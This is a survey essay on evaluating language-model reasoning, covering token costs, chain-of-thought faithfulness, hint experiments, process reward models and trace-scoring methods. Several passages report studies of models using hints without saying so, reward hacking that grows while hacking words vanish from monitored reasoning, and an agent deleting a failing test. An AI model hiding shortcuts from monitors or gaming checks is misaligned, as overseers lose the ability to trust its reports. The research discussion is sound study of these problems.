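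Even some sceptics saw a problem with the comparison to human reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, largely sides with Apple but concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

Newer models can complete more steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, R1 managed just over 100 steps of looking up and adding in one go, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of them and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but every model failed at the higher levels of Sudoku. They argue that a sudden drop in accuracy points to pattern matching instead of real reasoning. But their own formula for long solutions, p multiplied by itself once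 per move, produces a sudden drop without assuming any difference between the two. More recently, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept track of Lee's 1,000 room swaps, about as many steps as ten disks require.

### How systems choose how long to think

Developers can teach a model to weigh the cost of thinking by putting a price on tokens during training:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

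If λ is 1/100,000, another 2,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. The model learns habits that earn more reward on average, such as stopping early on questions that look easy, rather than calculating this for each question.

Penalizing a model for each token it uses can have side effects. Suppose a model trained with GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, answers an easy question correctly four times, using 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Without a penalty, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of λ = 0.00001 per token, the rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the shortest attempt has an advantage of 1.34 and the longest −1.34. These advantages would be the same if λ were a hundred times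 smaller. Even a tiny penalty can therefore push a model strongly towards short answers on questions it always gets right, and that habit may carry over to questions that need more thought.

After training, users can adjust this trade-off with the effort setting. The benefit usually shrinks as thinking gets longer. Claude Fable 5.1 gained a little over two index points each time its output doubled, so every further gain of that size cost twice as much as the last. If each doubling gains g and each token costs c, the best length is

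n = g / (c × ln 2)

When a correct answer is worth twice as much, g doubles and so does the best length. A user checking a medical dose should therefore choose a higher setting than one checking a film's release date. But the settings are hard to compare between companies, because each company defines its own levels. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), for example, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at "low" and "medium", but these levels are not standardized across the three.

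Agents have more options than thinking or stopping. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks to an agent that operates software through its screen. The agent can reason, call a tool, look at the screen again or check whether its last action worked. All of these take time, and some also change the situation, since getting another look may require a click. Reasoning further about where a button might be helps little if the agent can look at the screen.

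### Length and efficiency

A model may think for a long time because the task has many steps, because it is checking its work, or because it is making no progress. *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) tries to separate useful thinking from the rest with 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For each question, it divides the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the total number of thinking tokens. A model's efficiency is the average of these fractions, and a question counts as zero if the model never reaches the correct answer.

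| Model | Average tokens | Correct answers | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 943 | 94.3% | 49.6% |
| Grok 3 mini | 1,891 | 91.9% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,795 | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4,969 | 94.9% | 46.1% |
| QwQ-Plus | 5,738 | 89.6% | 44.6% |

Length was a poor guide to accuracy. QwQ-Plus wrote six times as much as Claude and got fewer answers right. The efficiency score is also a poor guide. Grok scored highest, although it used twice as many tokens as Claude and was less accurate. A model that takes 5,000 tokens to find the answer and then stops scores 100%, while one that finds it in 100 tokens and uses another 100 to check it scores 50%.

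The score also counts every token after the first correct answer as waste, even though the model has not yet verified that answer. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, and a check would correct half of the wrong ones without spoiling any right ones, raising accuracy by ten percentage points. At the rate of 1/100,000 of a correct answer per token, the check is worth up to 10,000 tokens, even though it leaves the answer unchanged nine times out of ten.

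Some continued thinking is wasteful. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on Hanoi puzzles with one to four disks, it often found a solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven disks, its later attempts were more often correct. Because continuing was wasteful on the small puzzles but useful on the larger ones, evaluators need to measure efficiency over many questions of similar difficulty, comparing the accuracy a model gains with the number of extra tokens it uses.

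## Why thoughts are hard to evaluate directly

Accuracy and token counts measure how much thinking helps on average, but not whether a particular thought was good. Burnell and colleagues suspect that evaluating thoughts may be impossible because thoughts are internal by definition. That reason is weak by itself, since mechanics and surgeons examine internal things every day.

An evaluator who cannot observe a system's thoughts has to rely on the system's report of them, and that report may not match the process that produced the answer. Even an accurate report is hard to grade, because there is no set of correct thoughts to compare it with. If developers reward or penalize the report, the system may learn to report something other than its actual thoughts.

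### Thoughts are internal

Nobody can make a complete record of a person's thoughts, but anyone who runs an open model can store every number it computes. QwQ-32B has 64 layers, each of which outputs 5,120 numbers per token, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens produces about 3.3 billion of these numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 6.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Companies can make the same record for models they don't release.

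A model's internal computation is hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that tracing how internal quantities affect an answer takes a great deal of computation on large models. Methods that need less computation, such as training a small network to read a quantity from the hidden state, can show that the hidden state contains the information but not that the model used it. Most methods also examine one token at a time, but a single step of reasoning usually spans many tokens.

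A model may also reach an answer in several ways at once. Asked for the square root of 144, it might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, calculate the root and match the question to similar ones from training, all in the same pass. If researchers block one route, another can still produce the answer. Barez and colleagues argue that a single written line of reasoning captures at most one of these routes. A model could describe several, but it would have to write much more, and models usually give only one. Much of the evidence for parallel routes comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, though larger transformers work on the same principles.

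Outsiders have trouble getting access to a model's chain of thought. Google, for example, gives its customers an encrypted record that they cannot read, and the optional summary is a separate report that can leave out parts of the chain of thought.

Some companies choose to hide their models' chains of thought, and there is an argument for doing so. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users could read every chain of thought, developers would be pressured to train models to write ones that look safe, which could make them less informative. They don't recommend for or against hiding them.

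### What it takes for a report to be faithful

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. In their example, a model calculates that a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to matter. If the model would still answer 30 after someone replaced "the hypotenuse is 13" with its negation, the step did no work.
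- **Causal dependence.** The answer has to come from the steps. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning it. The answer then came from the prompt, whatever the steps describe.
- **Completeness.** The text has to include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The steps have to follow the standards of correct reasoning.

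Soundness doesn't fit well with the other conditions. A model that adds incorrectly and writes down the incorrect addition has faithfully recorded bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason incorrectly and say soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. Treating correctness as a separate question is clearer, because an evaluator needs to know both whether the reasoning was good and whether the model used it.

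Many researchers assume, without checking, that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chains of thought, using excerpts from each. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument relied on this assumption, as it did in 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

### What people can report about their own thinking

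Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their own choices. They had shoppers compare four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

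Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold both, and the task was to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging as if by accident. Many then found the solution within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in this position explain their behavior with a plausible theory of what would cause it, much as an onlooker would.

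K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on how a researcher obtains it. People can accurately say what they are attending to while they work on a problem, such as the digit they are about to carry. Speaking may slow them down but usually doesn't change the course of their thinking. Reports become unreliable when a researcher asks afterwards for causes, as in Maier's experiment and the stocking study, because the person may never have attended to those causes.

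The two positions are largely compatible, and the distinction between them also applies to language models. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found features in the model that worked like a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and others that did the calculation. When they asked how the model had got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues list this as a failure of chain of thought, but it is closer to the stocking shoppers' explanations, because the model was asked about a process that had left no text for it to read.

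A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud because the model writes it before the answer. This is some reason to trust it, but Ericsson and Simon's conditions also assume that the speaker is trying to report their thoughts. A reasoning model learns to write text that leads to rewarded answers, and accurate reporting is at best a side effect.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to demand faithful chains of thought from models, even though people also give false accounts of their reasons. They say that developers can inspect a model's internal states, which nobody may freely do with a person's, and that training can push a model to state reasoning that doesn't reflect its real objectives.

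### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Turpin and colleagues described a close counterpart of Maier's experiment for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt contained solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

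In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. Another hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, giving the answer and leaving the model to decide whether to use it. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

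Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that included it, so brevity was not the reason for the omissions.

Anthropic then tested whether a model would mention hints more often if it relied more on its chain of thought. The researchers trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only the results. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints at first rose by about half, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test environments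 it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, when a medical question asked what increases the risk of cancer and a hint pointed to fish, the model wrote a long argument that fish was the right answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as used if the model gave a different answer without it and switched to the hinted answer with it. The measure is then

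mention rate = (hints used and acknowledged) / (hints used)

The acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, both of which may have raised the rate, and the version of R1 may also have changed.

The definition matters a great deal. Young graded the same 10,276 cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases, such as "professor said", and three other models judged the rest.

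| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Key words first, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A model can write that a professor favors option C and then argue for C on other grounds. Whether this counts as admitting the hint's influence is open to interpretation, and the choice changes the results. For hints that appealed to an expert, the overall rate was 53.9% by the first method and 97.3% by the second. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models by the first method and first by the second.

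Chance may also lower some of the acknowledgment rates, because models change some answers whenever the prompt changes. With the weakest hint, which only moved the target option to first place, models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. With the hint that the model had previously given a certain answer, they switched 650 times and acknowledged the hint in only 35.5% of those cases. If 186 of those 650 switches were also due to chance, and models mentioned the hint in none of those 186, the acknowledgment rate for the other 464 would be about 50%.

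These problems make any single percentage unreliable, but the basic finding has held up. Every model in Young's study sometimes changed its answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Reasoning models seem to mention hints more often than other models. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

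People who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so they may have just been keeping the answer short.

### Whether silence is unfaithful

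Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments count incomplete reports as unfaithful. Any description in words has to leave out most of what a network computes, so a chain of thought can omit the hint and still describe steps the model took. In their own tests, three small models omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But other measures, which test whether the text or its steps affect the answer, counted many of the chains that omitted it as faithful, including more than half for some models.

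Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if given more attempts. For each question, they generated 128 chains of thought, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability rose to almost 90% at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When metadata or black squares marked the answer, additional chains made little difference for any model. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the models' failure to mention the professor is incompleteness, since the models did mention the hint in some attempts.

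This is weaker support than it appears. If every chain mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of k chains does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each chain mentions the hint with probability p = 13%, the chance that at least one of k = 16 independent chains mentions it is 89%. A model could therefore get this score while leaving the hint out of about seven chains in eight, and someone who reads a single chain would usually see no mention of it.

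The distinction is sound, and Barez and colleagues partly accept it. They describe some chains as "lossy, not false", and agree that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The hint could have led the model to look for reasons to answer "fish", and those reasons could then have led to its answer. If so, its argument that fish causes cancer contains steps it really used, and shows the reader how it got from those reasons to "fish". But a reader who relies on the argument to predict what the model would answer without the hint will predict "fish" again and be wrong.

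An omission from a model's written reasoning can be harmless in one evaluation and serious in another. Hints are a useful test because the experimenter knows one factor that changed the answer and can check whether the model discloses it. However, a model that always disclosed the hint could still write other steps that had no effect on its answer.

### Thoughts a task requires

A model can copy an answer from a hint without reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not difficult enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder problems a model might have to write down its real reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make a general distinction between the necessity to think out loud, when a model cannot do a task without writing its reasoning, and the propensity to do so, when it could do the task silently but tends to write its reasoning anyway.

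The argument that models need a chain of thought for some tasks is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take in a single pass. If a task takes more steps than that, such as working through a list of a thousand swaps, the model has to write some of the intermediate results in its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text because models first learn to use words from human writing.

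Propensity is a much weaker guarantee. It depends on habits that training can change, for instance by rewarding shorter reasoning, and a model that knew someone was reading its thoughts might drop those habits. Korbak and colleagues say that most tests of faithfulness do not separate the two cases. The experiments with hints measure propensity, so their low rates should not be applied to long calculations that a model cannot do without writing them out.

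A task that is too hard to solve without writing forces a model to put some of its reasoning in the text, but other parts can stay in the hidden states. Suppose an agent has to repair a large program and decides to delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault. It may need thousands of tokens to understand the program, but the decision to cheat could take a single forward pass. The text would then show the work the task required but omit the decision an evaluator most wanted to see. Models could also come to use words in ways that people cannot follow. And as models such as GPT-6 Astra solve longer problems without writing, fewer tasks require any text.

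Even so, the distinction answers the broadest version of the objection to reports. A model can give a false reason for choosing an option on a quiz, but completing a long calculation while writing down a different one is much harder.

### Thoughts have no answer key

Even a faithful chain of thought is hard to grade, because there is usually no list of correct thoughts to compare it with. Even 62 × 79 has more than one good solution. A model can add 62 × 70 = 4340 and 62 × 9 = 558, or it can calculate 62 × 80 = 4960 and subtract 62. Both give 4898, but a grader whose answer key contained only the first solution would mark every line of the second as wrong. A good thought may also contain a false statement, as when a mathematician assumes something in order to refute it, and a true statement may be useless.

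DeepMind's usual comparison with a sample of adults does not provide an answer key either. Comparing the quality of thoughts would require the adults' thoughts as well as their scores, and researchers can only get those thoughts through the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson questioned.

The obvious substitute is the answer, but a model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still answer correctly. How much a right answer reveals depends on how easily bad reasoning could have produced it. Let s be the share of thoughts that are sound, and g the chance that an unsound thought ends in the right answer. If sound thoughts always succeed, then

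P(sound | right answer) = s / (s + (1 − s) × g)

Suppose that 60% of a model's thoughts about the five-object puzzle are sound and the rest do no better than a guess. If the model only has to name the object in third place, the chance g of guessing correctly is 1/5, and a right answer raises the probability that the thought was sound from 60% to 88%. If it has to give the order of all five objects, g is 1/120, and a right answer raises the probability to 99.4%.

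An evaluator can learn more about a model's reasoning by asking questions whose answers are hard to guess. This fails when the model remembers the answer from training, because it will then almost always answer correctly, however bad its reasoning is. It also fails when there is no answer key, as with a business plan or advice to a friend.

Many thoughts can be checked without an answer key. A program can check that 9 × 62 is 558 or that a line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines, whichever route the model takes. For such steps, correctness is easier to establish in a thought than in most ordinary text. It is still hard to judge whether a correct step was worth taking, and to grade steps that no program can check, such as a guess about what a customer wants.

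### Grading thoughts changes them

A developer who can grade thoughts will be tempted to train on the grades. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident when a penalty meant to stop a model from reward hacking also applied to its written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analyzed the run to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose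 from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the decline in hacking-related words.

We can roughly estimate what changed by treating the 26% growth as growth in the number of hacks, which it only approximates. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 open. At the end there would have been 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by a tenth. Hacking vocabulary fell much more, which suggests that the model also used fewer such words in reasoning where it still admitted a hack.

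Suppose a grader that reads a model's reasoning catches 90% of the shortcuts the reasoning mentions and 40% of those it doesn't. If a shortcut gets a reward of 1 when the grader misses it and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.1 for a shortcut the model mentions and 0.6 for one it doesn't. If an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.3. Training will move the model away from shortcuts it mentions and towards unmentioned ones, because unmentioned shortcuts get a higher average reward than honest work. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, mentioning a shortcut does not affect the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to stop mentioning them.

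Google's result agrees with an earlier study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), which Barez and colleagues cite. In that study, a model whose reward depended on a monitor of its reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while it continued to cheat.

But this premise is about training, and an evaluator can grade a finished model's chain of thought without using the grade to change the model. It is hard to keep evaluation separate from training over time, however. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers read chains of thought to find and repair exploitable training tasks, the next models will have learned in conditions that favor hacks nobody noticed in the text. They also recommend considering scores for monitorability (how well a reader can detect misbehavior from the text) when choosing which version of a model to release. That is sensible, but it could also select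 models that only look easy to monitor.

Leaving the text ungraded also doesn't ensure that it is honest. In Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints, the reward depended only on the answer, and the model still hardly ever mentioned the hint. At the start of Google's run, however, the model mentioned almost 89% of its hacks. The results may differ because many reward hacks require planning, while copying a hint does not.

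Korbak and colleagues think that rewarding good reasoning steps could make models reason more safely and allow training on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Barez and colleagues report that attempts to train models directly for faithfulness have had partial success, but that on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible explanations that had not produced the answer.

### Difficult or impossible

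People can change the circumstances that cause most of these obstacles. A company can give an outside evaluator access to its models, a tester can choose questions with checkable steps, and a developer can keep grades out of training. But the obstacles make evaluation expensive and uncertain, so Burnell and colleagues are justified in calling it "difficult".

It is impossible in principle to tell from a single chain of thought alone whether it faithfully reports how the model reached its answer. Suppose two models write the same three lines of working for 62 × 79. One needs the lines to get 4898, while the other has already computed 4898 in its hidden state and writes them anyway. Because the text is identical, even an expert couldn't tell from it which model used its working.

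But the two models would behave differently if someone changed 4340 to 4350 before they answered, and their hidden states would differ too. An evaluator who can run such tests has evidence that isn't in the text. The evaluator can find out whether a step was correct or whether it changed the decision without a complete description in words of everything the model computed, which is probably impossible to get.

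## Judging a thought by its content

The most direct way to evaluate a thought is to read it and decide whether it is good. Researchers have defined "good" in many ways. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts these definitions into four criteria that apply to each step of a trace, the written record of a model's reasoning.

### Four criteria and a lucky cancellation

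Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes:

```
Both numbers contain a 6.
Strike out the sixes.
That leaves 1/4.
```

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right because 64 is four times 16, but the method is wrong. Striking out the sixes in 16/63 gives 1/3, when the fraction is about 0.254. There are 360 fractions below 1 that have two nonzero digits on top, two on the bottom, and the last digit of the top repeated as the first digit of the bottom. The method works for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

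| Criterion | Question about a step | Striking out the sixes |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does it agree with the question and any documents supplied? | Passes, since both numbers do contain a 6 |
| Validity | Is it free of errors, or does it follow from earlier steps? | Fails |
| Coherence | Did earlier steps supply what it needs? | Passes, since the first line points out the sixes |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the correct answer? | Depends on the definition |

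Lee and Hockenmaier describe two definitions of utility. The first is progress along a known solution. Striking out digits makes no such progress, because the known solution divides both numbers by 16. The second is the chance of reaching the correct answer after a given step, which evaluators can estimate by sampling continuations. By that definition, striking out digits has almost perfect utility, because the correct answer is one line away.

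Groundedness is about agreement with the information in the question, unlike validity, which is about the model's inferences. A model that copied the fraction as 16/46 and correctly simplified it to 8/23 would have made a grounding error but no inference error. Lee and Hockenmaier call groundedness "factuality" in the published version of their survey. The earlier version avoided that word because its usual definition doesn't include agreement with the question.

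A step can also be valid without being coherent. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a trace that never explains where the 42 came from. The problem may require that sum, but a reader cannot tell. How much a trace may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Two groups of annotators disagreed about whether an explanation needs the line "A part of something is present in that something".

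### Step labels and process reward models

People can label each step by hand. In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Researchers use such labels to train process reward models, which take a question and the steps so far and score the latest step. An evaluator needs a threshold to turn these scores into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and treats the first step below it as the error. If the three lines about 16/64 scored 0.97, 0.20 and 0.35, the evaluator would conclude that the reasoning went wrong at the second line.

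Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically by estimating how often a step leads to the correct answer. This trains the model to judge utility instead of validity. A process reward model trained this way could learn to approve of striking out the sixes. Lee and Hockenmaier report that, among models built on the same base, those trained on utility were significantly worse at judging validity than those trained on validity labels. Training only on examples that did well on both criteria produced a strong model. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also reports that a model trained on automatically generated labels was very poor at locating errors.

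### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges of reasoning on 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. One solution requires an angle with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The annotators marked that step and did not grade the ones after it, because it is debatable whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong value is itself correct.

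The judge receives the problem and the numbered steps, and has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A judge that passes everything has a = 0 and b = 1. An ordinary average would give it 50%, but its F1 is zero.

Among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A grader who checked only the final answer would have missed all of these errors. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so current models may have lower rates.

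Most process reward models at the time did badly on the harder problems. Zheng and colleagues got better results by simply prompting general language models to criticize each solution. A later process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached an F1 of 78.3% on ProcessBench but only 37.3% on *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a harder test built from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of its problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a judge cannot rely on recalling the right number. Annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions.

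| Judge | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5% |

Weak judges failed because they approved nearly every step. Llama's scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. These judges are from 2025, and newer models probably do better. But a judge's score on one set of problems is evidently a poor predictor of its score on harder ones.

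Models can misjudge unusual solutions even when the mathematics is easy. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models as judges of solutions to simple linear equations, where a program can label every step exactly. Models that judged standard solutions well often failed on valid but non-standard ones, especially when they had to find the first invalid step. A majority vote could make this worse, because the judges' mistakes were systematic. A panel of several different models, the approach of *Reasoning Jury* (2026), will help only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

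The first step that looks wrong may also come after the real error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a plausible step may raise suspicion only once its consequences appear. A judge that reads one step at a time may therefore blame the wrong step.

### Comparing traces as graphs

Judging steps in order suits a worked solution better than a long chain of thought, in which a model tries an idea, drops it and comes back to it. For such traces, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, propose the ME² principle, which covers the effectiveness and efficiency of both the organization of the whole trace (macro) and the individual steps (micro).

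Zhang and colleagues' method first splits a trace into steps. A language model then decides which earlier steps each new step continues from, which turns the trace into a graph whose branches can split and merge. To judge the organization, the model summarizes each stretch of the graph in response to a separate prompt. To judge individual steps, it reads only the main path from the question to the final answer. The model compares two traces on all four dimensions and picks a winner, then repeats the comparison with the order of the traces swapped. Zhang and colleagues keep only the verdicts that are the same both times. The 16/64 trace would do well on efficiency at both scales but should fail on micro-effectiveness.

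They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare traces in this way and trained a smaller model on 103,000 of its verdicts. The smaller model gives each trace a score r, and

P(trace A is better than trace B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

On about 1,500 new pairs, it agreed with the verdicts 88.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with them 78.6% of the time when it read the traces without the graphs, mostly because it called many pairs a tie. But DeepSeek had also produced the verdicts, so these figures measure how well one model imitates another, not whether a mathematician would prefer the same traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a smaller version of the process reward model in the table above, agreed with the verdicts 46.3% of the time, about the same as random guessing. This low score is less serious than it seems because every trace in the comparison had a correct answer and many pairs differed mainly in organization.

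Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on DeepSeek's judgments. When the smaller model picked the best of 16 attempts by Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 44.7% to 64.0%, even though the smaller model had been trained only on traces with correct answers. So tidy reasoning does tend to accompany correct answers. Some of this may be due to length, since models often write their longest and messiest attempts when they are struggling. Choosing the shortest attempt each time would be a useful comparison.

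### The parts of an argument

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) score reasoning without reference to the correct answer. They start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. In "The streets are wet, so it rained", the wet streets are the data, the rain is the claim, and the unstated rule that rain wets streets is the warrant. Toulmin's other parts are backing for the warrant, qualifiers such as "probably", and rebuttals. Kim and Yang add two labels from the psychology of metacognition, one for monitoring one's own thinking and one for evaluating it.

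A small classifier gives each sentence one or more of these eight labels. The score is then

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V measures how closely the labels on each sentence match an approved list, such as a claim or data alone. C depends on how the labels follow one another:

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

Data followed by a claim is a good transition, and monitoring followed by a qualifier is a bad one.

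Suppose a model writes "Both numbers contain a 6. The fraction therefore equals 1/4." If the classifier labels these sentences as data and claim, V and C are both 1 and the trace gets a perfect score. If the model then adds "Wait, can I strike out digits? Maybe not.", the classifier would probably label these sentences as monitoring and qualifier, and the score would fall, although this doubt is the best thought in the trace. Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score high and that correct but hesitant reasoning can score low.

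TRACE was tested on 26,320 traces from seven models. Across 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74, while the length of the reasoning correlated at −0.15. This mostly shows that models write tidier arguments on benchmarks that are easy for them. The score is less informative about individual traces, since the average gap between traces with right and wrong answers was only 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the subject. The score also misranks some models. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 got 93% right with an average TRACE score of 0.605, while GPT-OSS-120B got 77% right with 0.644.

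The labels are another source of error. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand and sometimes disagreed. The classifier's average F1 against their labels was 0.67. Its lowest score was 0.55, for warrants, which are often implicit. The mistake in the 16/64 trace is in the warrant.

Kim and Yang improved a small model by adding TRACE to its training reward. The model solved 77.9% of school mathematics problems when trained with rewards for accuracy and length alone, and 84.7% when TRACE was added. It may have learned to reason better from the extra reward, even though the TRACE score doesn't show whether a given step is correct.

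### A model's most confident traces

A model that answers the same question several times will produce both good and bad traces. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, argue that the traces a model is most confident in matter most, because many systems use confidence to choose which answer to give. They sampled 16 traces per question and measured the model's confidence in each trace as the average probability it gave to the least likely 10% of tokens. They then graded a sample from the 10% of all traces with the highest confidence.

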